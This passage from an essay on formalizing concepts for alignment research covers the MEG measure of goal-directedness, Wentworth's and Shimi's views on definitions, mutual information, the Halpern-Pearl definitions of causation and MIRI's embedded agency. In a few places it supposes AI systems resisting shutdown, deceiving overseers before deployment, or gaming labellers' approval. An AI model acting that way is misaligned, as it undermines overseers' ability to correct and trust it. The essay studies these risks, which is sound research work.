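In the formula, π is the system's actual policy and Π_U is the set of most-random policies. D is a decision, Pa is the information it depends on, and |dom(D)| is the number of options.

The paper's example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes one way or the other. If it heads for the cheese with probability p, the formula reduces to

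$$\mathrm{MEG}=\ln 2+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

A mouse that moves at random scores 0 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). One that picks the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that picks it 90% of the time scores 0.37, and one that always picks it scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

The formula also gives 0.37 for 10%, and a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and defend it by arguing that the measure tracks how unlikely the performance is to be an accident. They note that making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance would remove the oddity.

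MEG also blocks Shah's construction, provided U depends only on things in the environment, such as who ends up with the cheese. The twitching machine then scores zero with respect to anything it cannot affect. If U may depend on the system's own actions, any policy that never acts at random scores the maximum, which is why MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

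Whether MEG confuses trying with succeeding depends on how the researcher models the situation. Suppose a mouse badly wants the cheese and always follows its smell, but has a poor nose and smells the cheese on the correct side only 60% of the time. If the model treats the mouse as responding to the cheese's actual position, p is 0.6 and the mouse scores 0.02, the same as a mouse with an excellent nose and hardly any interest in the cheese. If the model includes the smell as the information the mouse acts on, following it is the single best policy available and the score is 0.69. MEG can therefore give full credit for trying, but only if the researcher already knows what the system perceives, and for a language model often nobody knows this. The ratio that Everitt and colleagues use handles the problem by testing capabilities separately.

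In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated agent had to cross a grid to a goal without falling off a cliff. The researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and measured the MEG of policies that were optimal for each version. The score fell as the goal grew, because there were more ways to succeed, which made success weaker evidence of a purpose. When they instead had the method search for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained that very well. MEG thus measures evidence that a system is pursuing a goal, rather than its effort or success.

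It only partly meets Shimi's requirements. It gives competent but imperfect players a positive score and random ones zero, as he wanted. It also does fairly well on subgoals. The researchers proved that if a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high on the intermediate outcome as on the distant one. An agent that is goal-directed about next week must therefore also be goal-directed about tomorrow, so researchers need not look far into the future for evidence. But the score covers only the variables that someone thought to include. A system could be resisting shutdown and still score low if nobody had included a variable for whether it is running.

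The measure does worse when an application needs a high score to be sufficient for danger. A system's maximum score grows with the number of decisions it makes and the number of options at each. A Go program with about 360 options on each of 150 moves cannot exceed roughly 880 nats in one game, while a thermostat that makes the right on-or-off choice every minute reaches about 1,000 nats in a day. Dividing each score by its maximum would still leave the thermostat level with a perfect Go player. A mesa-optimizer also scores the same as a table of stored responses that produces identical behaviour, although only the mesa-optimizer performs a search.

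Approval-directed systems expose the same weakness. Any uniquely optimal policy gets the top score for its decision problem, whatever its goal, so a perfect approval seeker ties with a perfect paperclip maximizer. One could separate them by scoring both only on outcomes in the distant future. A system that cares about its overseer's approval of the present action might score low on those, since the converse of the theorem about intermediate outcomes doesn't hold. This would partly spell out the intuition that Shimi couldn't articulate, though it amounts to measuring how far into the future a system's goals extend.

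MacDermott and colleagues list further limits of MEG. It describes behaviour in the situations a researcher observes, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves lead them into different surroundings. Computing it requires running many policies in the system's environment, which may be impractical for large problems. They suggest that looking inside a network could help, once researchers can do so reliably.

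Shimi had reached a similar position in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*. He argued that people who worry about goal-directedness ultimately care about a range of behaviours, so a definition should specify that range. Checking whether a system falls within it would probably still require knowledge of the system's internals. One commenter asked about a goal-directed system that temporarily behaves differently in order to deceive. Shimi replied that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. This answers the objection to the definition but is little help to someone who has to score a model before deployment, when the deceptive behaviour may be all they can observe.

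### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard direct most of their criticism at MEG, but some of their cases are less damaging than they look. In one, they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, so random and optimal movement are the same. They argue that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed then depends on how one models its choices. But if every choice leads to the same utility, only one level of success is possible. The most random policy that achieves it is a coin flip, so the formula gives zero for any behaviour. In a similar case, they object that zero is then both the highest and the lowest available score, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. This is true, but it isn't a problem for a measure of evidence, because the mouse's behaviour in such a place gives no evidence either way.

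Their example with two mice raises a more serious problem. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to judge whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The causal diagrams behind MEG require influence to run in one direction, but here it runs in a loop. Game theory has tools for such loops, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Since real AI agents work alongside people and other agents, a measure that only covers a single agent in a passive environment leaves out many of the cases that matter.

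Looking inside the system is also difficult, because different systems, or different parts of one system, may implement the same goal in different ways. A goal may also lie partly outside the system, as when a mouse learns to find cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow. To test whether goals can be detected inside networks, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to identify a network's task from its weights. Once there was enough data to judge, this classifier did no better than chance. They take this to show that networks do not encode goals directly.

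The experiment supports a narrower claim, because a choice between two sorting tasks is a very limited kind of goal and the classifier was given a network's raw weights, not its activity while running. Arghal and colleagues do study that activity, combining behavioural tests with probes of a language model agent's internal representations. They also change the environment in controlled ways to see whether the apparent goal survives, which partly addresses the worry that MEG depends on the situations observed. Their method still requires a person to specify a candidate goal first.

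The argument about cheese is the hardest to answer. However precisely we describe the mouse's goal, we can always add a further condition and ask whether the mouse wanted that too. No amount of observation settles every such question, but an application determines which of them need an answer. A person deciding whether to let a model run unsupervised needs to know if it will try to stay switched on, but not whether it values running for its own sake, or only on weekdays, unless the difference would change what it does under her supervision. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to accepting this. They are amenable to treating the measures as useful tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings, and they recommend observing agents in realistic simulations instead of trying to pin down their goals. If they are right, no single definition has to be the true one, which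 is what Carnap held about explication.

### Triangulation

Wentworth advises working on one use-case at a time, because certain considerations stand out in a particular context. The researcher then looks at how each consideration appears in the next case, and tries to unify the results only at the end. Wentworth compares this to triangulating a point on a map, and he doesn't expect a good concept from fewer than three use-cases. He picks cases that feel as different from one another as possible while still seeming to involve the same phenomenon. By that standard, Shimi's four applications are a poor sample, because all of them come from the literature on dangerous AI and three rest on worries about convergent subgoals or systems that pursue the wrong objective.

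Wentworth's own cases range more widely. In an interview for AXRP's episode 15, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he says he began with the bacterium *E. coli* and with financial markets. A bacterium in a dish with a sugar cube tracks whether the sugar around it is getting more or less concentrated. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This behaviour is enough to bring a whole dish of bacteria to the cube. Biologists describe it as gathering information and pursuing a goal, but their models are equations for chemical reactions, in which nothing is labelled as a goal. Wentworth wants a way to identify the goal from the equations, and to do the same for neural networks.

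When Wentworth looked for the utility function of an ideal market, he found a result in economics that there need not be one. By the usual theorems there should be, because nobody can reliably extract free money from an ideal market, and a system that can't be exploited like this must be maximizing some expected utility. But suppose that the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and after some trading with outsiders hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will now exchange one for the other depends on which trades they made. If the trades enriched people who like Apple, the market will value Apple more highly. The theorems assume that preferences don't depend on the path, and markets violate that assumption.

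Shah's construction would still supply a utility function over the market's entire history, but that function would not help predict the next trade. "Maximizes a utility function" is thus too broad a definition if utility may depend on anything, because it then includes every system. It is too narrow if utility may depend only on current holdings, because it then excludes markets, which nobody can exploit. Wentworth responded that the theorems needed revision. He could not have learned this from Shimi's list, because every application on it involves a single machine.

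On AXRP, he also answers the objection that a very advanced AI may have little in common with a bacterium. He thinks of an ideal agent as a limit that real systems approach to different degrees, with people closer to it than *E. coli*, and *E. coli* closer than a rock. He argues that the way to find out what the limit looks like is to study real agents and notice where the existing mathematics doesn't fit them.

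Using several applications to pin down one definition assumes that they all require the same concept, and here they may not. A concept that covers bacteria cannot also be sufficient for the arguments about mesa-optimizers, since a bacterium has no plans and no overseers to deceive. Treating the concept as a matter of degree doesn't easily resolve this, because different applications can require different rankings. The goal of winning predicts AlphaGo's moves far better than any simple goal predicts what a person does in a day, so a scale based on prediction will tend to rank AlphaGo higher. But a scale meant to indicate danger has to rank the person higher, because the person will resist being killed and AlphaGo will not resist being switched off.

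A researcher in this position can give up one of the applications, or she can use two separately named concepts, one for systems whose behaviour a goal predicts well and another for systems that take themselves into account when they plan ahead. Using two names takes little effort, and it keeps people from treating evidence that companies build software to complete tasks as evidence that the software will resist shutdown.

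## How a formal definition is chosen, and how it goes wrong

A researcher who has decided what a concept must do still has to choose a formula for it, and usually many formulas would fit. In 2021, Wentworth proposed a test for this choice, using a comparison he credits to Shimi. The reasons for a definition are like a set of equations, and the definition is like their solution. If the equations have only one solution, the researcher has some reason to trust it in situations nobody has checked. If they have many and she picks one because it is easy to work with, her definition is ad hoc, and one of the others may be the concept she had in mind.

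### Correlation and mutual information

Wentworth illustrates the test with an invented story set in the early twentieth century. Engineers want to measure how much information one quantity contains about another, such as how much a noisy thermometer reveals about the temperature of an engine. The statistician Karl Pearson suggests the square of his correlation coefficient:

$$\rho^2=\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[XY]-\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X)\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

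The correlation between X and Y is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they are always equal, and it is easy to calculate. Then the Bell telephone company has to build a secure link for the military. The enemy can observe a signal Y, which must reveal nothing about the secret message X. The engineers make sure X and Y have zero correlation, but the enemy can still read the messages.

A signal can be uncorrelated with a message and still reveal information about it. Suppose the message X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the signal is Y = X². X and XY, which is X³, both average 0 because the −1 and the 1 cancel, so the correlation between X and Y is zero. But an eavesdropper who sees Y = 0 knows that the message is 0, and one who sees Y = 1 knows that it is −1 or 1. Her chance of guessing the message correctly rises from one third to two thirds.

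In the story, a Bell researcher named Claude Shannon proposes mutual information instead. It is the average number of bits (binary digits) needed to send X, minus the average number needed if the receiver already knows Y:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y),\qquad H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Identifying one of three equally likely messages takes log₂3 (about 1.58) bits. A receiver who knows Y needs no bits a third of the time and one bit otherwise, which averages 0.67. The mutual information between X and Y is therefore about 0.92 bits. It is zero only if X and Y are independent, in which case the eavesdropper learns nothing.

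The engineers chose squared correlation because it is 0 for independent variables and 1 for equal ones. But one could apply the same function to both variables before taking the correlation, and the result would still have both properties. Suppose the pair (X, Y) is equally likely to be (0, 0), (1, 2) or (2, 1). Its squared correlation is 0.25. If the engineers square every number first, the pairs become (0, 0), (1, 4) and (4, 1), and the squared correlation drops to about 0.001. Taking square roots recovers the original numbers, and the engineers' two reasons give no grounds for preferring either result. Mutual information is 1.58 bits in both cases, because X determines Y exactly and relabelling the values doesn't change how many bits are needed to send them.

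Bell could also have patched the first design by requiring that other functions of X and Y be uncorrelated too. Comparing X² with Y would have exposed the leak in the example above. Wentworth expects such a list to become unmanageable. One of his readers pointed out that if the list included every function of X and every function of Y, it would be equivalent to requiring zero mutual information. Patching would then eventually lead to the right condition, but the engineers couldn't tell from the patches how much of the list was still missing.

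Shannon's argument also relies on an idealization, because the figure of 0.92 bits is the saving per message when Bell encodes long runs of messages together. If Bell encodes one message at a time, the best code uses one digit for one of the three messages and two digits for each of the others, an average of 1.67 digits. A receiver who knows Y still needs 0.67, so knowing Y saves exactly 1 bit. Another reader made the general point that mutual information describes a channel used indefinitely and is not very informative about a single use.

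*Math That Clicks*, a forum post that credits its main idea to the researcher Andrew Critch, gives similar advice, which is to prove, where possible, that only one formula has the desired properties. It begins with a poor guess, that people gain information about a hypothesis when its probability goes up. By that definition, an astronomer who believed in Newton's physics would have lost information about it on learning that Mercury's orbit didn't fit. The post then sets out four requirements for the information in an event:

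1. The more certain an event is, the less anyone learns from it.
2. Information is never negative.
3. An event that was sure to happen gives none.
4. The information in independent events adds up.

The only formula that meets all four requirements, apart from the choice of unit, is −log p, where p is the event's probability. Its average over all possible events is Shannon's H. Anyone who objects to the formula has to say which requirement is wrong, and that is easier to argue about than whether the formula "captures" information.

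The fourth requirement, additivity, rules out 1 − p, a simpler formula that meets the first three. The best reason for additivity comes from sending messages, where the number of digits needed for two unrelated messages is the sum of the digits needed for each. Someone without such a task in mind could reasonably ask why information should add up.

Both sides of the dispute over applications can therefore cite Shannon's measure in their favor. Application-led researchers can say that a task determined the formula. Theory-led researchers can reply that the task was to send messages efficiently, and that the same formula then settled a question about secrecy that had played no part in its derivation. Wentworth's story fits both descriptions, since the useful application was one that led to a single formula, but the engineers were working on a different application.

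Some formulas that look ad hoc are justified by what they can be used for. One reader complained that variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is no better a measure of spread than the average distance. That is right as an account of the word "spread", but predicting how much a total will vary requires variance, because the variances of independent quantities add up. Suppose a fair coin pays +1 or −1, while a second gamble pays 0 half the time and +2 or −2 a quarter of the time each. The average distance from the mean is 1 for both, but the variances are 1 and 2. As a result, the total of 100 independent coin tosses has a standard deviation of 10, while the total of 100 independent plays of the second gamble has one of about 14.

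### Objections to mutual information

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to use. A cryptographic hash function turns a number into a string from which nobody can feasibly recover the number. Suppose someone picks a large random number X, publishes the hashes of X and X + 1, and deletes X. The two strings have high mutual information, because a person with unlimited computing power could try every number until one gave the first string, and then work out the second, but nobody could do this in practice. The reader who raised the example concluded that correlation misses some information that people can use, and that mutual information includes some that they can't.

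An ordinary encrypted message usually has plenty of mutual information with the original, but it stays secret because decoding it without the key would take too long. As Wentworth said, zero mutual information is enough to keep Bell's messages secret, but requiring it would rule out most of the encryption in use today. A better measure for this problem would have to specify how much computing the eavesdropper can do. The application supplies that condition, which the everyday idea of information doesn't include.

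Another objection is that mutual information doesn't measure how close a guess is to the right answer. Suppose someone has to guess a number from 1 to 10, all equally likely, and can ask either whether it is odd or whether it is above 5. Either answer provides exactly one bit. If the number is odd, the best guess is 5 and the squared error averages 8, compared with 8.25 without asking anything. If the number is at most 5, the best guess is 3 and the squared error averages 2. The reader who raised this problem had chosen squared error for his own work on categories, but admitted that he had no principled reason to prefer it to absolute error. Absolute error gives the same ranking here, with averages of 2.4 and 1.2.

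Wentworth answered that people care about rough size because it affects many other things. If the number is the height of a wall in bricks, the rough height determines whether a tall person will bump his head, whether a bookcase will fit and whether the neighbours' garden will be in shade. Whether the number of bricks is odd affects almost nothing, and noise soon wipes out that information. On this view, the structure of the world determines which information is useful, and a theory could describe that structure without referring to what anyone wants.

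A critic offered a counterexample in which detailed images of one brick are stored on hard drives buried on the moon. Most of the information about the wall that is far from the wall would then be on those drives, but a person choosing a ladder still wouldn't care about it. Wentworth replied that what matters is how many different places the information reaches, and that these images are in only one. This answers the counterexample, but the user's aims still matter, because a bricklayer who has to alternate two colours of brick does care whether the number of bricks is odd. Wentworth's claim is about what is likely to matter to most people for most purposes, which may be enough for a general theory but not for the bricklayer.

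Someone also asked why there should be only one right formula. Wentworth replied that the reasons may determine a whole family of formulas, provided the intuition covers all of it. The mistake is to want something more specific than the reasons determine and then choose arbitrarily, like wanting a circle, giving reasons that determine only a sphere, and picking an arbitrary circle on it.

### The traps that Shimi describes

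A definition can be ad hoc even if the proofs built on it are rigorous. It is ad hoc when its formula fits the idea poorly, and a proof that starts from the formula can't reveal that. Newton and Leibniz based calculus on infinitely small quantities, for which they had no sound foundation, and later mathematicians replaced these with limits. One reader thought the original version was the ad hoc one, but Wentworth thought it was less ad hoc than limits because it matched people's ideas about change more closely. Abraham Robinson made the original version rigorous in the 1960s.

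Shimi has described how easily a researcher forgets this. He trained in theoretical computer science, and when one of his informal arguments collapses, he is tempted to fill his notebook with equations because mathematics feels more like real work. In the first of the two traps he describes, a researcher rushes to write a formula and then studies the formula instead of the idea. His example is his own proposal to define goal-directedness with a set of behavioural statistics. Wentworth pointed out that the definition was ad hoc, and their discussion led Shimi to write the essay containing the test. Shimi thinks the same haste can make researchers skip the applications, as he had done himself.

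The only remedy he offers is to avoid becoming too attached to a formula. A researcher who does this will look for counterexamples and keep returning to the intuitions and applications the formula was meant to serve.

The second trap is to judge a definition by the standards of pure mathematics, which Shimi lists as complexity, elegance and generality. He thinks most good formal work on confusing concepts needs only graphs, probability distributions and a little geometry and analysis. A possible exception is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to act when none of the available hypotheses fully describes the world. It relies on much harder mathematics, and he suspects its applications are themselves unusually mathematical. Advanced tools may also be needed later to work out what a simple definition implies, much as number theorists use difficult methods to prove statements that anyone can understand.

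Shimi welcomes elegance unless it makes a definition less accurate, since an elegant definition that drops a crucial feature of the concept is at best a simplified version of it. *Math That Clicks* is more favorable to elegance, but it proposes a test of fit, which is whether someone who saw only the formula, with all the suggestive names removed, would think of the concept. Shimi also sees little reason to generalize a definition to every kind of space if only ordinary Euclidean space will ever come up. He worries less about the published work than about newcomers, who may conclude that they need a lot of mathematics before they can contribute.

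He gives the opposite advice to people from philosophy and the social sciences other than economics. They already distrust formulas, so he encourages them to build more mathematical models. An exchange under *Math That Clicks* shows what they would gain. The post describes a contraction, in mathematics, as something that brings points closer together. A reader objected that a contraction must shrink every distance by at least some fixed factor. The function √(x² + 1) brings any two numbers closer together but shrinks some distances by almost nothing. A true contraction of the number line, applied repeatedly, always settles towards a single point, whereas this function, starting from 0, gives 1, 1.41, 1.73 and so on, growing without limit. The phrase "brings points closer together" describes both, so readers need the formula to see that only a true contraction is guaranteed to settle.

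### Causation and the loaded gun

Wentworth invented his story, so he could decide which formula would fail. The study of actual causation is a real example of a definition under repair. Actual causation relates particular events, as in "the faulty brakes caused this accident", unlike a general claim such as "smoking causes cancer". Shimi modelled his work on goal-directedness on Halpern's work on causation, so the record of that work also gives some idea of what Shimi could expect.

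In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl mention that courts often have to establish what caused a harm before they can decide who is responsible, and that AI systems use the concept of causation to diagnose faults or explain events. The standard legal test, called the but-for test, asks whether the harm would have happened without the act. It fails when another cause would have produced the same harm. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown, so according to the test her throw was not a cause.

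The definition that Halpern and Pearl published in 2001 represents a situation by variables, with equations that say how each depends on the others. An event X caused an outcome if both happened, if no smaller part of X would pass the test on its own, and if the investigator can find some other variables W, and imagined values for them, such that:

1. with W at the imagined values, changing X would prevent the outcome;
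2. with W at the imagined values and X as it really was, the outcome still happens, even if any of the remaining variables go back to their actual values.

To test whether Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, the investigator imagines that Billy doesn't throw, and then the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. To test Billy's throw, the investigator imagines that Suzy doesn't throw. The first condition holds, but under the second the investigator can restore the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and then the bottle doesn't break even though Billy throws. This works only if the model has a separate variable for whether each rock hits the bottle, since the two children are interchangeable in a model of the throws alone.

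Hopkins and Pearl soon found a case that this definition gets wrong. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun:

$$D=(A\wedge B)\vee C$$

A loads B's gun, but B doesn't shoot. C shoots and kills the prisoner, so A didn't cause the death. But if the investigator imagines that B shoots and C doesn't, the prisoner dies only if A loaded the gun. Both conditions then hold, so A's loading the gun counts as a cause of death even though nobody fired it.

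In 2005, Halpern and Pearl strengthened the second condition by requiring that the outcome still happen when only some of the variables in W take their imagined values and the others stay as they are. If C doesn't shoot and B, as in reality, doesn't either, the prisoner lives, so A's loading of the gun no longer counts as a cause.

A different problem remained in both the 2001 and 2005 definitions. Suppose an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in it. The man survives, and most people would say the antidote had nothing to do with it. Under both definitions the antidote is a cause, because if the assassin had used the poison, the man's survival would have depended on the antidote.

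No adjustment to the two conditions can fix this without affecting other cases. The man survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, and a forest burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a match. When both alternatives hold in each case, the equations and the facts have the same form, but people call the lightning a cause of the fire and deny that the antidote caused the survival. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that causation must involve more than the equations, and added information about what is normal. Poisoning coffee is abnormal, so an investigator should not imagine it when there was actually no poison.

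Under the 2001 definition, a cause is always a single event, and other researchers had relied on this to work out how hard causes are to compute. Halpern and Pearl believed that their revision preserved this property, but Halpern's 2008 paper showed that it didn't.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) changed the definition again. The investigator may now hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. To show that Suzy broke the bottle, the investigator holds fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit it. Under this restriction the second condition always holds, so the definition can drop it. The new version is simpler, and checking whether something is a cause takes less computation in the worst case. The three versions compare as follows on some of the cases Halpern discusses.

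| Case | Intuitive answer | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Billy's late throw break the bottle? | no | no | no | no |
| Did loading the unfired gun kill the prisoner? | no | yes | no | no |
| Did the antidote save a man whom nobody had poisoned? | no | yes | yes | part of a cause |
| Did the lightning burn the forest, if the match would have been enough? | yes | yes | yes | part of a cause |
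| Did the antidote save the man, if the assassin used poison only because of the antidote? | no | yes | yes | yes |

An event is "part of a cause" if it belongs to a combination that counts as the cause only as a whole. The lightning and the first antidote get the same answer because their equations match. Halpern finds this answer reasonable enough for the antidote, though he also suggests adding normality. None of the three definitions handles the last case, so he needs normality there too.

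### Whether the repairs converge

All three definitions agree whenever the simple but-for test identifies a cause, and Halpern proved that anything the 2015 version counts as even part of a cause is a cause under the other two. The repairs have therefore removed causes that seemed spurious and added none. For example, the first two versions imply that if a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the two people who voted against her become causes of her victory once a third candidate joins the race, even if nobody votes for him. The 2015 version does not count them as causes.

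But the 2015 version can be too strict. In one of Halpern's examples, five ranch hands vote on whether to go on a round-up. The first two decide if they agree, the first decides if the other four all vote against him, and otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so the group goes. Halpern's intuition is that both of the first two votes caused this result. The 2015 definition counts only the first vote as a cause, because if the second man had switched, the first would have been alone against the rest and his choice would still have won. Halpern gets both votes to count as causes by adding variables that record which part of the rule decided the result.

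Extra variables could also have fixed the loaded-gun example. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) adds a variable for whether B fires a loaded gun, which B did not do. When this variable is set to its actual value under the second condition of the 2001 definition, the prisoner lives, so A's action is not a cause and the definition needs no change. Halpern proved that whenever the 2001 version identifies a single event as a cause and the 2005 version does not, adding variables can make the 2001 version agree with the 2005 one without changing how the original variables behave.

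The loaded gun example thus showed that something was wrong with the definition, but not what to change. Strengthening the second condition, adding a variable, or forbidding imagined values would each solve the problem. In Wentworth's terms, the example adds one more equation, but the system still has many solutions.

An application sometimes gives a reason to choose one repair over another. Halpern describes a system that uses the definition to find the causes of software errors. The program's specification determines the variables, so users cannot add one whenever an answer looks odd, and they have cases in which only the 2005 condition gives the right result. Someone analysing a story about a prisoner is freer to add variables, but even there the variable that Halpern's proof constructs can be artificial, and he found no general method for choosing natural ones.

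That freedom also makes the definition hard to refute. Halpern showed that an investigator can make the same event switch between being a cause and not being one infinitely often by adding variables one at a time, without changing the relations among the old ones. Under suitable assumptions, taking normality into account limits this to at most one change, from cause to non-cause. In 2005, Halpern and Pearl had defended the dependence on the model as a strength, because people who disagree about a cause often disagree about how the situation works, and the choice of model makes that disagreement explicit. They accepted that the choice is subjective and depends partly on what the model is for. Their defense is fair for an invented story with two readings, but it also lets a defender of the definition answer any counterexample by saying that the critic chose the wrong variables.

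In 2005, Halpern and Pearl considered holding variables at their actual values but decided against it, because they thought some genuine causes show up only when the investigator imagines other values. Ten years later, Halpern adopted that restriction. It causes a problem in law, which was one of the original applications. Suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. A court would typically want to treat the second company as a contributing cause, but under the 2015 definition it isn't one, since the first company's pollutant was enough by itself. The earlier versions can count it as a cause, but only if the first company could have dumped some intermediate amount, which seems irrelevant to the second company's responsibility. Halpern suggests leaving such questions to a separate measure of blame.

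Researchers have not settled on a final version since then. The definition in *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) lets users choose which imagined situations count. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reviews four leading versions and argues that none should be the definition of actual causation. Halpern wrote in 2015 that he knew of no convincing way to show that a definition is right, and that the most anyone can hope to show is that it is useful.

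In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) tries to escape the cycle by deriving his definition from the role that actual causation can play in communicating and learning a causal model, instead of from intuitions about examples, which he regards as often subjective. Its verdicts are almost identical to those of his 2021 definition. This agreement is some evidence that the intuitions were tracking something useful, though it would be stronger evidence if different people had proposed the two definitions.

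## The case for theory without a specific application

Halpern and Beckers could test a definition of causation against court cases and software faults, but some theorists doubt that alignment's central concepts are ready for such tests. They think the confusion is more basic than any particular application, so a researcher who starts from an application will still be working with confused concepts.

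### Confusions beneath the applications

MIRI's 2018 update gives the example of AlphaGo, which would not take over the world even with enormous computing power, partly because it reasons about a Go board and not about the world. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the world involves. It can't require that a system's hypotheses literally include the real universe, because ancient people reasoned well about the world without knowing that physical equations describe it. Perhaps the system needs internal models that are small representations of reality. MIRI then asks why a hunter-gatherer's muddled picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a representation and a chessboard doesn't.

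Omohundro's argument raises the same puzzle, because it applies only to a machine that can represent the world outside itself. This supports MIRI's claim that one confusion can underlie many applications. It also shows that a researcher can find such a confusion by starting from an application.

MIRI gives two reasons for not waiting until an application requires conceptual research. First, developers may never need to understand optimization to produce it. Evolution produced human brains without any understanding of optimization, and those brains came to pursue things like ice cream and birth control instead of the spread of their genes. Second, MIRI expects that researchers will have to resolve some confusions before they can resolve others. If so, adding more people at the last minute would not help much.

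The update supports this argument with an example from the history of physics. Michael Faraday filled hundreds of pages with notes and diagrams on electromagnetism, and James Clerk Maxwell turned Faraday's intuitions into what MIRI describes as three lines of mathematics. Others could then learn the ideas quickly and build on them.

Maxwell's equations are good evidence that formalizing an intuition can transform a field, but the people behind them had plenty of contact with electromagnetism, and at least one of them had an application. Faraday's intuitions came from decades of experiments. Maxwell's 1865 paper contained twenty equations, and the short version that students now learn owes much to Oliver Heaviside, a former telegraph operator who was also working out how signals travel along cables. MIRI's plans in 2018 were closer to this way of working than its reputation suggests, since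 they included building software to test the researchers' intuitions.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued for working on unrealistic problems in a dialogue that MIRI published. It is set in a world with aircraft but no calculus or Newtonian physics. Beth's institute, worried that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not arrive there, is studying how to fire a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon, and that pilots can steer as they go. Beth keeps answering that he draws "much too straight a line" from the mathematics to future rocket designs. She argues that anyone who could plan a Moon landing would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

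Simple arithmetic shows what Beth's institute would learn. A cannonball falls about 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over a distance of about 7.9 kilometres. A ball fired at 7.9 kilometres per second therefore falls as fast as the ground drops away beneath it, and it never lands. This explains what an orbit is, though it is useless for aiming cannons.

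Beth has another reason for simplifying. When she explains why a complicated design would miss the Moon, its inventor can always reply that his rocket won't do that. A precise toy problem lets one person show another that he is wrong. Applications serve the same purpose in application-led research.

The dialogue's weakness is that its readers already know that orbits have a simple theory and that studying cannonballs leads to it. Beth herself says that it is hard to know in advance which questions will turn out to matter.

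### Embedded agency and curiosity

MIRI's counterpart to the cannonball is a family of puzzles about agents that are part of the world they act in. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys what goes wrong when researchers use the usual formal models of rational choice to describe such agents. In one puzzle, an agent that knows its own program can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It looks for a proof of what each choice would yield, then makes the choice with the higher proven payoff.

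Surprisingly, it can end up taking the five. Consider the statement

$$P:\quad \text{if I take the 5, I get 5; and if I take the 10, I get 0.}$$

Suppose the agent finds a proof of P. It then takes the five. Since it doesn't take the ten, the second half of P is an "if" statement with a false condition, which logicians count as true. The first half is true anyway, so P is true. Hence if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can verify this reasoning about itself. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. An agent that searches for long enough can therefore find the proof and take the five.

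A person choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill can imagine taking the ten and see that it is worth more. It is harder to say what imagining an option means when the agent is a program whose choice is already a mathematical fact. Textbook models avoid this problem by treating the agent as separate from the world, so all its options stay open.

MIRI's *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), which closes the series of posts on these puzzles, disclaims a direct link between most of them and particular failures. It raises the concern that basic concepts of agency stop working when the agent is part of the world, and that developers will be in a bad position if they have no others.

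The post also defends curiosity as a working attitude, though not as the ultimate reason for the research. A researcher who asks only about practical impact is tempted to accept shaky premises to reach a conclusion, while a curious one keeps examining the assumptions that bother her. In a comment on *Embedded Agents*, the first post of the series, the leader of MIRI's agent foundations team described embedded agency as a reworking of the old agenda around "one central curiosity based goalpost".

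This is a psychological claim, and the evidence for it is the experience of the people who make it. Shimi reported the opposite, blaming his digressions on working without applications. Both accounts may be accurate, since curiosity could help a researcher notice a bad assumption without helping her decide which interesting questions to drop.

### Definitions that must withstand optimization

Wentworth argues for theory differently in *Why Agent Foundations?*. He begins with a plan he considers obviously bad, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train a powerful AI to pursue the good ones. The AI will then pursue whatever looks good to the labellers. It may also learn a goal that matches the labels during training but not elsewhere. In either case, the plan would appear to work at first.

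Wentworth traces both problems to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good proxy once people or machines optimize for it. In his example, Soviet planners rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got tiny, useless nails. When they rewarded total weight instead, they got nails like lumps of steel. A definition of goodness that is only roughly right will therefore fail under a strong optimizer. He wants a mathematical formulation of a concept that still works as intended under heavy optimization, which he calls a True Name. Looking for the True Name of human values, or of a trained system's goal, soon leads to more basic concepts such as optimization, abstraction and world models.

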